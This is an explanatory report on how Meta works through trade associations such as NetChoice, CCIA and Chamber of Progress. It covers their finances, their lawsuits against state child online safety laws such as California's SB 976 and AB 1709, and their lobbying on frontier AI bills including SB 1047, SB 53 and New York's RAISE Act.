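# Meta's trade associations and the fight over state AI and online safety laws

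## The trade groups and Meta's place in them

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, takes part in American politics under its own name and through trade associations. These are non-profit bodies that companies in one industry pay to lobby and sue on their shared interests. The three most relevant here are NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress. Meta belongs to the first two, which sue US states over online safety laws. Chamber of Progress is further left and lobbies on many of the same subjects. Meta was one of its first backers in 2021 but left in 2024, so attributing the group's later work to Meta requires separate evidence. The groups also lobby on frontier AI bills, which place safety, disclosure or audit duties on developers of the most capable AI models.

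### What a company gets for its dues

Companies join trade groups partly to save money. A company that wants to follow bills in fifty state capitals can hire its own people in each one or share the expense with its competitors.

Unlike a shared lobbyist, a trade association can sue on its members' behalf under a rule called associational standing, unless the claim requires individual members to take part. When an association sues this way, its members don't have to be named in the case title. NetChoice and CCIA brought the 2021 challenge to Florida's content moderation law, and the case carries their names, although the law applied to Facebook as directly as to any other site.

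Companies also keep paying associations they partly disagree with. Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (2024) quotes an unnamed former sustainability chief at a tech company, who said its lobbyists liked the chamber of commerce's work on cyber security, data privacy and tax, and thought this outweighed a climate position they knew was a bad fit. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, called this a "cop-out", arguing that associations depend on corporate fees, so a company that pays them can tell them to stop.

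The subject there was climate, and the sustainability chief may never have worked at Meta, but the same reasoning applies here. If companies judge an association as a whole, then membership alone is weak evidence that a company backs any one of its positions. Freed's reply is strongest when one member provides a large share of the funding, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to find out.

### What the law makes public

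Most tax-exempt organisations in the US must file a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authority. Those with under $200,000 in revenue and under $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version. The public can see an organisation's revenue, spending, senior staff pay and grants to others in these returns, but not which companies paid it or how much each one paid.

The money a trade association gives out is easier to trace than the money it takes in. Issue One, a political reform group, used 2024 tax filings to show that NetChoice gave $580,000 to Patriot Voices. The grant was NetChoice's largest to any non-profit and made up more than three quarters of what Patriot Voices raised that year. The filings do not show which NetChoice members supplied the money.

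Lobbying law also requires disclosure. Federal lobbyists file reports on each client. In one report, filed with the U.S. Senate during a fight over antitrust bills, the lobbyists had to name the bills, the bodies they contacted (both houses of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission) and the individuals who did the work. The Senate register also lists Chamber of Progress as a client of an outside firm, Avoq, from April 2022. States keep their own registers. In Washington State, an employer of registered lobbyists must report every year even if it has nothing to report, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*.

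These forms cover contact with officials, so they contain little about lawsuits or television campaigns, which are two of the main things the trade groups do.

The industry's involvement is sometimes hard to see. Brookings' *History repeats itself with Big Tech's misleading advertising* describes television advertisements from the American Edge Project in which small-business owners urged Congress not to weaken American technology. Viewers had no way to tell that Facebook had founded and funded the group. CCIA's commercials in the same campaign were clearly the industry's own.

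### NetChoice

NetChoice started work in Washington in 2001 as a coalition of online businesses facing barriers to e-commerce. Its early causes included interstate wine shipments, online property listings and sales tax, according to NetChoice's *About Us*. It wants to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression" and lists limited government among its principles. It leans right, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of mostly conservative state legislators, once named it private sector member of the year.

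Steve DelBianco is the group's president and chief executive. Its board includes Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Paul Taske directs a litigation centre. In 2023 the group cited Meta, YouTube and Etsy as examples when it described its membership to a court. By January 2026 its members also included Amazon, Netflix, Snap, X and OpenAI.

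NetChoice has long sued states. It won an injunction against a Maine law on how minors may use online services, and Maine repealed the law in 2010. Later it sued six states over internet sales taxes. It did all this with very little money. According to *Netchoice*, a page in ProPublica's database of non-profit tax returns, its revenue was $1.7 million in 2017 and $3.2 million in 2020.

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how platforms moderate content. NetChoice and CCIA challenged both, and NetChoice's revenue more than quadrupled that year, to $14.6 million. NetChoice sued several more states in 2024, and Impala's *NetChoice* puts the group's revenue for that year at $22.6 million, about seven times the 2020 figure.

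### CCIA

CCIA is much older and began by opposing dominant companies. Seven technology chief executives started it in 1972, by its own account, and its first big cause was the federal antitrust case against IBM. It welcomed the break-up of AT&T and worked with regulators before a judge ruled in 1999 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly. It now defends some of the world's largest companies against antitrust bills, though it would say it has always stood for open markets.

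CCIA is less clearly partisan than the other two groups. It works on trade, patents, copyright and spectrum as well as speech, and has offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom. Matt Schruers has been president since 2019. Facebook was already a member in January 2021, when it appeared alongside Amazon, Google, eBay and Cloudflare on a copy of the CCIA homepage held by the University of Innsbruck. Meta listed CCIA among its associations for 2025.

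Litigation is a growing part of the work. CCIA runs a litigation centre that challenges laws directly and files amicus briefs (written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case). In May 2026 it put Burke Kappler, who had spent 19 years at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of its litigation, which it called an expanding portfolio (CCIA, 2026). Impala's *Computer and Communications Industry Association* puts CCIA's 2024 revenue at about $24 million, slightly more than NetChoice had.

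### Chamber of Progress

Adam Kovacevich, who had led Google's US policy team, launched Chamber of Progress in March 2021. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) called it centre-left and observed that lobbies follow the party in power. Democrats then held the White House and Congress. Kovacevich promised the group would work on income inequality, the safety net and climate change as well as the usual industry subjects, such as defending Section 230. Critics on the left have called the group a front for its funders.

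Chamber of Progress's first partner companies included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber and DoorDash. Meta was still a partner in October 2022, when Frost and Lagana (2022) interviewed the group's founder, Adam Kovacevich, for the consultancy Brunswick. The group is the smallest of the three. ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress* lists revenue of $9.7 million for 2024, nearly all of it recorded as payment for services, whereas NetChoice records its income as contributions. Kovacevich earned about $524,000 that year, more than the head of either older group had earned in 2023.

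The three groups compete to some extent for the same companies' money, but they also work together. CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress submitted a joint brief in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon (*FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae*, 2023). Meta still belonged to all three at that time, so it was helping to pay for briefs in a lawsuit against a competitor.

### Where the money went in 2022

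The other two groups' accounts make it harder to explain NetChoice's finances by its lawsuits. The table gives revenue in millions of dollars. The figures come from the three ProPublica pages (CCIA's is *Computer And Communications Industry Association*), except the 2024 figures for NetChoice and CCIA, which come from Impala.

| Year | NetChoice | CCIA | Chamber of Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 9.3 | – |
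| 2018 | 1.5 | 9.2 | – |
| 2019 | 2.2 | 8.6 | – |
| 2020 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 2021 | 14.6 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| 2022 | 34.1 | 84.1 | 29.9 |
| 2023 | 15.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 2024 | 22.6 | 24.0 | 9.7 |

Income at all three peaked in 2022 and fell by more than half the next year, while NetChoice kept suing. That pattern fits an advertising campaign better than litigation, and there was a campaign against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley that would have restricted how the largest platforms favour their own products. NetChoice's *Big Tech Has Spent $36 Million on Ads to Torpedo Antitrust Bill*, a news article on the group's website, lists CCIA as the biggest spender, at more than $23 million, and includes NetChoice among the conservative-leaning groups that also bought ads.

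By November, the Tech Oversight Project's *Google, Apple Rivals to Launch Ad Campaign for Bill Against Big Tech* (2022) claimed that the industry's groups, including these three, had raised their total spending on television ads to over $120 million. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the big companies and had an incentive to choose a high number. Still, the three groups together took in about $110 million more in 2022 than in 2021, so the claim is at least the right order of magnitude.

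NetChoice's own accounts show that it spent $31.6 million in 2022, only about $2.1 million of it on salaries. *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress' most aggressive oversight* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022) reports that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021, in addition to the advertisements. Congress did not pass the oversight bill the companies opposed.

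The campaign also changed who spoke for Meta. Using figures from the advertising tracker AdImpact, Walsh (2022) found in *Internet Regulation* that Facebook had dominated the previous year's airtime on the subject, with $41.7 million of advertisements calling for updated internet rules. In 2022 CCIA led the advertising, opposing the bills in Congress. The two sets of ads concerned different rules, so they did not directly contradict each other, but viewers could have learned more about Meta's position from Facebook's ads than from CCIA's.

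The litigation explanation fits NetChoice's revenue better when 2022 is excluded. Over the other years, revenue rose from $3.2 million to $14.6 million, then $15.3 million, then $22.6 million, as the group's cases multiplied. The summary figures don't show how much of that money paid for lawyers.

### Who decides what the groups say

Chamber of Progress has the clearest rule on corporate influence. Its corporate partners cannot vote on or veto its positions, and it does not speak for any single partner, according to its statement in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*. Kovacevich told Axios at the launch that funders would not sit on the board either, which he said set the group apart from others in Washington. In 2024 the rest of the board consisted of four unpaid members, including Maura Corbett, who runs a communications firm, and Julie Samuels of the New York industry group Tech:NYC.

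Under the rule, Chamber of Progress's positions were never formally Meta's, even in the years when Meta paid. Meta may still have had influence, because a partner without a vote can leave and withdraw its money, and a group with under $10 million a year would notice the loss.

NetChoice and CCIA say far less. Neither group's public description of itself explains how it adopts a position or what happens when two large members want opposite things. CCIA says it promotes the "collective interests" of its members' industries, and its board of directors appointed Schruers. NetChoice publishes its principles and names its staff. Kovacevich's remark implies that companies in other groups do vote, but he was promoting an alternative and did not name NetChoice or CCIA. The extracts from the two groups' tax returns list directors but not their employers.

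### Meta's own list

Meta's political engagement page lists 166 associations, coalitions and membership organisations for 2025, excluding a duplicate, and another 76 "third-party groups". The list includes NetChoice and CCIA but not Chamber of Progress. It also includes TechNet, which *Wired* once called tech's most powerful advocacy group, and the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI.

Much of the rest of the list has little to do with technology policy. Meta lists the US Chamber of Commerce, the chambers of most states, and those of places as small as Kuna and Prineville. It says it picks groups active in internet debates or in the communities where it operates. The third-party groups range from the Cato Institute and the Federalist Society to the American Constitution Society. They also include the American Edge Project and Brookings, which had published the complaint about American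 Edge's advertisements.

Meta calls the list "representative", so a group's absence does not by itself prove that Meta has no tie to it. For Chamber of Progress, the evidence is that Meta left in 2024. Meta also writes that it does not always agree with every position these organisations take, and that membership should not be read as an endorsement. The disclaimer is convenient, but Meta is also bound to disagree with some positions taken by 242 groups.

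Meta does not publish what it pays NetChoice, CCIA or any other group on its list, though it links to its federal lobbying reports and its political contributions, including those to four state political committees it supports. Slightly more is known about Amazon's payments. The Tech Oversight Project's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023) reports that Amazon gave TechNet "at least $10,000" in 2022, a very low minimum.

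Meta's share of NetChoice's budget is unknown, and an average is a poor guide to it. NetChoice has around three dozen members, so equal shares of its 2024 revenue would be about $600,000 each. Dreamwidth, a small blogging site, is a member and could hardly pay that much, so the big companies must pay well above the average. Meta is one of the biggest, but it could be covering a twentieth of the budget or a third. Nor is it known whether Meta pays a flat fee or adds money for particular lawsuits and campaigns, or whether its payments also rose in 2022.

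## Lawsuits against state online safety laws

Lawsuits are the most visible activity that Meta's dues help fund. When *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a new suit on 13 November 2026, NetChoice's website listed 27 cases against 18 states and the city of Chicago. Most challenge laws on social media, though a few concern other subjects, such as online marketplaces. CCIA is a co-plaintiff in four of the 27, two in Florida and two in Texas.

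### How a challenge works

A typical case begins when a governor signs a law that restricts what platforms may show minors, or that requires parental consent or warning messages. Often before the law takes effect, NetChoice sues the state's attorney general, who would enforce it. NetChoice sues on behalf of its members, which is known as associational standing. It usually brings a facial challenge, which asks the court to strike down the law as a whole rather than only as it applies to one company. The main claim is nearly always that the law violates the First Amendment.

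Before trial, NetChoice asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement of the law until the judge decides the case. To get one, it must show that it is likely to win, that its members would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction is fair and in the public interest. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning usually determines whether the court grants the injunction. These cases can last for years, so an early injunction is almost as valuable as a final victory to a company that would otherwise have to rebuild its product.

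NetChoice cites each win in its next case. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Ryan Nelson did very little new analysis before blocking a California rule on hiding "like" counts, because an earlier NetChoice victory was "on-point authority".

### What Meta gains

When a trade association sues, Meta shares the legal bill with its competitors and keeps its name out of the case title. When Meta and other companies sued California under their own names in November 2026, the Associated Press ran the unflattering headline *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (Ortutay, 2026). A party to a lawsuit must also answer the other side's demands for documents, and it is harder to get documents from an association member that is not a party.

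Meta's connection to these lawsuits is partly visible. In one California case, NetChoice gave the court detailed evidence about only three platforms: Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, and YouTube. In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025), the California Attorney General's office described the plaintiff as a trade association for the same companies that work to keep children "glued" to their platforms.

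NetChoice also helps when Meta is fighting a state alone. When Meta took *Meta Platforms v. Vermont* to the US Supreme Court, NetChoice supported its petition with an amicus brief. *Affidavit of Service* (Tosel, 2026) records that the brief was served on 20 March 2026. Other members may have cared about the legal question, but the brief still helped Meta more directly than a suit on behalf of the whole membership. A similar brief for Meta in Washington State remains unconfirmed.

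### Two rulings from 2024

Two decisions in the summer of 2024 changed which laws this method works against.

*Moody v. NetChoice* dealt with the Florida and Texas content moderation laws of 2021. The Supreme Court's reasoning helped the industry, because it treated a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards as engaged in expression, much as a newspaper editor is. But the justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. A group bringing a facial challenge has to work through a law's full range of applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. This means collecting a lot of evidence before an injunction hearing, especially for a law that covers many kinds of website. In a footnote, the majority left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds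 only to what users do online.

Weeks later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. The law required companies to write a report on each service children were likely to use, describing the risks to children and a plan for reducing them. The court held that the reports were probably compelled speech. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to force a person or company to speak. The facial challenge to the requirement met the standard set in *Moody* because the requirement raised the same problem for every company it covered. The judges sent most of the rest of the case back to the district court. Opponents of AI bills later used the compelled speech ruling in their arguments.

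Several rulings share a title because Bonta is the defendant in nearly every NetChoice suit against California. The 2024 decision and the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) both came from a suit that NetChoice filed in 2022. Nelson's 2025 opinion came from a different suit, over a law on addictive feeds.

Together, the 2024 rulings made laws that require companies to display messages easier for a trade association to challenge than laws that regulate feeds. This is because a required warning is the same for every company, whereas each company's algorithms are different. NetChoice has since sued Colorado, Minnesota, California and New York over warning labels.

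### California's SB 976

California passed SB 976, the addictive feeds law, in 2024. It bars platforms from giving minors a feed based on information about them unless a parent consents. Even with consent, a default setting limits the feed to one hour a day until the parent changes it. Other provisions restrict notifications, hide like counts, make minors' accounts private and require annual reports on how many minors use the service. Platforms must also assess users' ages starting in 2027.

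NetChoice sued on 12 November 2024. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that the law restricted minors' access to protected speech while "impairing adults' access along the way". In late December, Judge Edward Davila blocked only the notification and annual report provisions. NetChoice appealed, and in January 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused the whole law while it considered the case.

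NetChoice brought both facial and as-applied challenges over feeds. An as-applied challenge is a claim that a law is invalid when enforced against a particular party, here several of NetChoice's members. The California Attorney General's *Answering Brief* (2025) argued that NetChoice could not bring the as-applied claims without those members taking part.

Nelson's opinion of 9 September 2025, for a unanimous panel, agreed with the state. An association can sue for its members if it passes three tests:

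- the members could have sued on their own
- the interest at stake is relevant to the association's purpose
- neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual proof

NetChoice failed the last requirement for suing on its members' behalf, which is that the case can be decided without their participation. Judge Nelson reasoned that whether the First Amendment protects a feed depends on how its algorithm works. An algorithm that carries out human editorial instructions is likely to be expressive, but one that only gives users what they appear to want probably isn't. NetChoice accepted that each member was unique, so the judges needed the companies themselves to explain where their algorithms fell between the two.

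The facial challenge failed because NetChoice had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The group needed evidence about how the law applied across the whole internet to win that challenge, and it needed its own members to take part in the case to challenge the law as applied to them.

NetChoice did win on like counts. California's SB 976 let a platform show a minor a post but not the number of people who liked it, so the restriction depended on the message. That triggered strict scrutiny, under which a state must use the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. Relying on the 2024 *Bonta* ruling, the court thought California could encourage voluntary filters instead. It upheld the private account setting and considered NetChoice's challenge to the age checks premature.

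NetChoice complained in its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) that the panel had offered no workable test for when a feed is expressive. It had a point, since it is hard to say how much human direction a machine-learning system involves. But Davila still cited the panel's opinion as authority in August 2026.

Other companies benefited from NetChoice's partial win, so its members can end up paying for a lawsuit that helps a competitor. TikTok, which is not a member, asked the court to confirm that California could not enforce the blocked provisions against it. It argued that the injunctions were not limited to NetChoice's members (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*).

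Chamber of Progress, which Meta had already left, also joined a brief in the 2025 appeal.

### Meta sues in its own name

On 13 November 2025, Meta, Google and TikTok each filed suit against SB 976. In the opening paragraph of its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta wrote that it "does not bring this complaint lightly", but that the Ninth Circuit had made its individual participation necessary. Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban* (2025) describes the complaints as nearly identical, and all three went to Judge Davila.

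Meta compared itself to a newspaper that chooses articles for local readers and to a bookshop that sorts its shelves by category. It said its employees write the content rules and design the algorithms that apply them. It also warned that SB 976 would make it harder to push down posts that some teenagers find upsetting.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila (2026) rejected the request in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. Each company claimed that it was telling users it thought they would find certain posts interesting. Davila answered that the companies make no such judgement, because they leave it to software that predicts what will hold a user's attention. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts the judge's example of a platform that promotes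 cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good. Davila considers a ban on posts about self-harm different because it is a value judgement.

Masnick disagrees in *Edward davila stories*. He argues that a guess about what someone wants to see is still an opinion, and that publishers and shops make such guesses all the time. Bookshops do, but a person usually makes the guess. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the same protection applies when a company uses an algorithm to make it.

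Meta's point about upsetting posts seems weaker. SB 976 restricts feeds that use information about the individual user, and it exempts cases in which the user has expressly asked to block or demote something. Meta could still apply its own content rules to a feed that is the same for every teenager.

The companies appealed. Davila refused a second time to block the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that on 10 September the companies pressed the appeals court for an order. The appeal was still pending in early November, and TikTok had to obey the feed rules in the meantime.

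### Why the companies also sued separately over AB 1709

California's next law, AB 1709, is stricter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it bans personalised feeds and autoplay for anyone under 16. Platforms must delete an under-16's account unless they can offer it without those features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026), penalties reach $50,000 per affected minor for knowing violations and $25,000 for negligent ones.

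Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately again on 4 November. Meta's suit challenges the law only as applied to Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*). Two of its five counts rest on the First Amendment. In the other three, Meta argues that Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites, overrides the state's rules. Meta did not challenge the requirement to verify users' ages.

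The 2025 standing ruling is probably the main reason Meta and Google did not rely on NetChoice to challenge AB 1709. The law raises the same question about feeds in the same federal circuit, and Meta had said a year earlier that the ruling forced it to sue. NetChoice's other cases support this explanation. That autumn it brought its own challenge to California's warning-label law, and it also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised feeds but falls outside the Ninth Circuit.

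The ruling only partly explains the separate suits. TikTok would have needed its own suit anyway, because NetChoice does not represent it. The Section 230 claims may not require evidence about each company's algorithm, and Meta may have preferred to keep all its claims in one case.

EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* calls the new suits mostly a rehash. The privacy group had filed a brief for California in the earlier case. Its description is fair for the First Amendment claims, but Davila's August order did not address Section 230. Meta also argues that its own tools, including a coming two-hour default limit for minors, are a better alternative to the ban. Rijo notes that many of those limits appear in the settlement Meta reached with California and other states in August.

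### Wins and losses

The table covers the main rulings since August 2024 and the suits filed in autumn 2026.

| Date | Law | Plaintiff | Result and later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California design code (risk reports) | NetChoice | Win on the reports; most other issues went back to the district court |
| August 2025 | Mississippi (age checks, parental consent) | NetChoice | Loss: the Supreme Court allowed enforcement during the case |
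| September 2025 | California SB 976 | NetChoice | Mostly a loss; win on like counts |
| November 2025 | Colorado (warnings) | NetChoice | Win: preliminary injunction |
| February 2026 | Virginia (one-hour daily limit) | NetChoice | Win: preliminary injunction; the state appealed, with argument set for 28 October |
| June 2026 | Ohio (parental consent) | NetChoice | Loss: the Sixth Circuit reversed an earlier win |
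| August 2026 | California SB 976 (feeds) | Meta, Google, TikTok | Loss; appeal pending in November |
| October 2026 | California AB 56 (warnings) | NetChoice | New suit |
| November 2026 | California AB 1709 | Meta, Google, TikTok | New suits |
| November 2026 | New York S4505 (warnings) | NetChoice | New suit |
| November 2026 | New York SAFE for Kids Act; a Vermont law | NetChoice | New suits |

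Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the Supreme Court's order against NetChoice in the Mississippi case, but wrote that the state's law was probably unconstitutional. In his view, NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms justified the Court stepping in so early.

Colorado's law required platforms to warn users under 18 after an hour's use in a day, or whenever they were online between 10 pm and 6 am. Judge William Martínez treated the warnings as compelled speech. Virginia limited under-16s to an hour a day without parental consent, and Judge Patricia Giles found that the law would fail even a test more lenient than strict scrutiny, partly because it exempted video games. Virginia's limit covered whole platforms, which probably helped NetChoice because the judge did not have to examine each company's feed. The appeals court has twice refused to let Virginia enforce the law while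 it appeals, most recently by a 2–1 vote in August 2026.

The Ohio ruling is the most serious defeat. According to Masnick and Gellis, who are scathing about the decision in *Netchoice stories*, the Sixth Circuit held that any rights at stake belonged to the children who use social media, not to the companies NetChoice represents. This objection differs from the one in California, and Meta could not overcome it by suing in its own name. The majority also found that the law survived strict scrutiny. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented on both points.

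That ruling also shows the risk of relying on earlier wins in new cases. Meta cited NetChoice's lower-court win in Ohio in its own complaint against SB 976, and an appeals court reversed that win seven months later.

The Colorado and Virginia wins came from individual district judges, while most of the losses came from higher courts. Ten or so cases are too few to prove a trend, but an appeals court's ruling binds every district judge beneath it, so the losses matter more than their number suggests.

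The newest suits fit the division of labour that the California rulings encouraged. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported the challenge to California's warning law in late October. NetChoice sued over New York's warning law on 13 November, and *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reported the other two suits on 25 November.

### The case for the laws and the groups' reply

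The states' argument begins with how much children use these services. California's legislature found that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one platform, and that more than a third say they use one almost constantly. It also relied on a US Surgeon General's report that linked social media use to depression, self-harm and worse sleep. At a hearing in June 2026, the state described a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video appeared in her feed.

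California also argues that SB 976 leaves families in control because a parent can switch the feed back on. Support for these laws is bipartisan. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia, including Texas, Idaho, New York and Vermont, filed a joint brief in the 2025 appeal. New York and other states backed California again in the companies' own suits.

NetChoice and its allies reply that minors have First Amendment rights too, and that a state cannot make those rights depend on a parent's permission. They rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. They add that age checks burden adults, who must prove their age before they can read or post. Platforms would also have to identify a child's parent, which is hard without collecting a lot of personal information.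 The companies say parents already have the tools to set limits.

Much of the dispute is over how much proof of harm a state needs. In *Brown*, California admitted that it could not show that violent games directly caused harm, and it lost. The Sixth Circuit thought Ohio's evidence was stronger, because the Surgeon General and other researchers had found a potentially significant connection between social media and serious harm. Masnick and Gellis object that the Surgeon General conceded in the same report that there is no causal proof, and described real benefits, particularly for LGBTQ children whose parents disapprove of them. Many of these laws could survive if courts accept a plausible link, as the Sixth Circuit did, but the states' evidence looks weak if courts require proof of causation, as the justices did in *Brown*.

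## Campaigns on frontier AI bills and federal preemption

The trade groups fight frontier AI bills mainly by writing to legislators and governors. Between 2024 and 2026 they opposed four such bills in three states. California's governor vetoed the first, and the other three became law.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the four. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure, cause mass casualties or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The original text also required a "positive safety determination", a finding that the model lacked hazardous capabilities.

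Chamber of Progress (2024) objected early, in an 11 March letter to the state Senate's judiciary committee. It complained mainly that the bill regulated developers rather than the people who misuse their models. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model, so developers would be responsible for changes they had not made. The group also thought that certifying a model as safe before training it was practically impossible.

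Meta wrote to Wiener in its own name in June. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and governments had not yet agreed on benchmarks for safety testing. He also warned of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes the letter as Meta's first public attack on state AI regulation.

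Open source mattered more to Meta than to its main competitors. Meta let anyone download and modify its Llama models and could not control what people did with their copies. It argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be held responsible for every later use. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open source or cover start-ups.

Eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, sent Governor Gavin Newsom a joint letter asking him to veto the AI bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced the letter on 28 August, days before the Assembly's deadline. In the letter, which NetChoice (2024) published, the signatories repeated the argument about misuse and called the harms "entirely theoretical". Neither Meta nor CCIA signed.

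The AI Alliance, which Meta launched with IBM, also favoured a veto. Its undated statement discusses a possible veto, so it must predate Newsom's decision in September. The Alliance objected to the burden on open-source developers and said it had first raised its concerns publicly in May.

| Argument | Chamber of Progress (March) | Meta (June) | Joint veto letter (August) | AI Alliance (by September) |
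|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source duties | In passing: policy should encourage open and closed models alike | Central | Only a general appeal to "openness" | Central |
| Developer liability for misuse | Central | Yes, as a threat to open releases | Central | Not raised |
| Missing standards | Certification is unworkable | Central: no benchmarks exist | Outcomes are hard to certify, and it is unclear which models are covered | Not raised |

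The misuse argument was public three months before Meta's letter, and the AI Alliance spoke up a month before it. Meta therefore did not start the public campaign, but the dates cannot show who started it in private. Meta had co-founded the Alliance, and it may still have been a Chamber of Progress partner in March, since it left at some point in 2024. It could have raised its concerns with either group before writing to Wiener. The groups could also have reached the same objections by reading the same bill. Meta's letter is the earliest of the four to include the complaint that testing benchmarks did not exist, and the August signatories made that point only more loosely.

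The claim that the harms were theoretical has become harder to defend. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) describes testimony that, by May 2026, three leading AI companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The signatories' narrower point, that nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties, was better supported.

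Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the most advanced models (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). This objection does not appear in the March and August letters. It is closer to the position that small developers can build dangerous models too, which CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet later said they had taken on SB 1047.

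### California's SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with a much narrower bill, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information instead of proving that their models are safe. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

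The bill's opponents won substantial concessions before it passed. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee added an independent audit requirement in July. By September, legislators had removed it and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributes these changes to "opposition concerns", without tying them to particular opponents.

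Chamber of Progress, which Meta had left by then, still opposed the bill outright. CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, better protection for trade secrets, and no duties for models that others had substantially modified. They also objected to the revenue threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. That objection is somewhat at odds with the industry's usual warning that AI bills hurt start-ups, but it makes more sense from associations whose largest members would have to comply while smaller rivals would not.

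Neither NetChoice nor Meta is on the committee's list of opponents. After Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, Meta called it "a positive step", although CCIA and Chamber of Progress had urged him to veto it. Meta had not openly championed the bill, and a company risks little by praising a law that has already passed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required developers to publish a safety framework, but it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences, and gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

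All three trade groups had signed a joint letter against the bill on 12 May. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) quotes their objection to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". Meta belonged to only two of the groups at the time, NetChoice and CCIA.

NetChoice's policy director followed with a letter on 17 June, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025). It argued that AI developers should not be liable when criminals misuse their models, just as carmakers are not liable when drivers speed. The comparison leaves out the safety standards that carmakers must meet before they can sell a car. Hedger was more persuasive on the bill's wording, which used terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" without specifying what would satisfy them.

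Meta does not appear to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act, but it did lobby. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet had concentrated their lobbying spending in New York on bills like this one. This spending shows that the bill mattered to Meta, but not what its lobbyists asked for.

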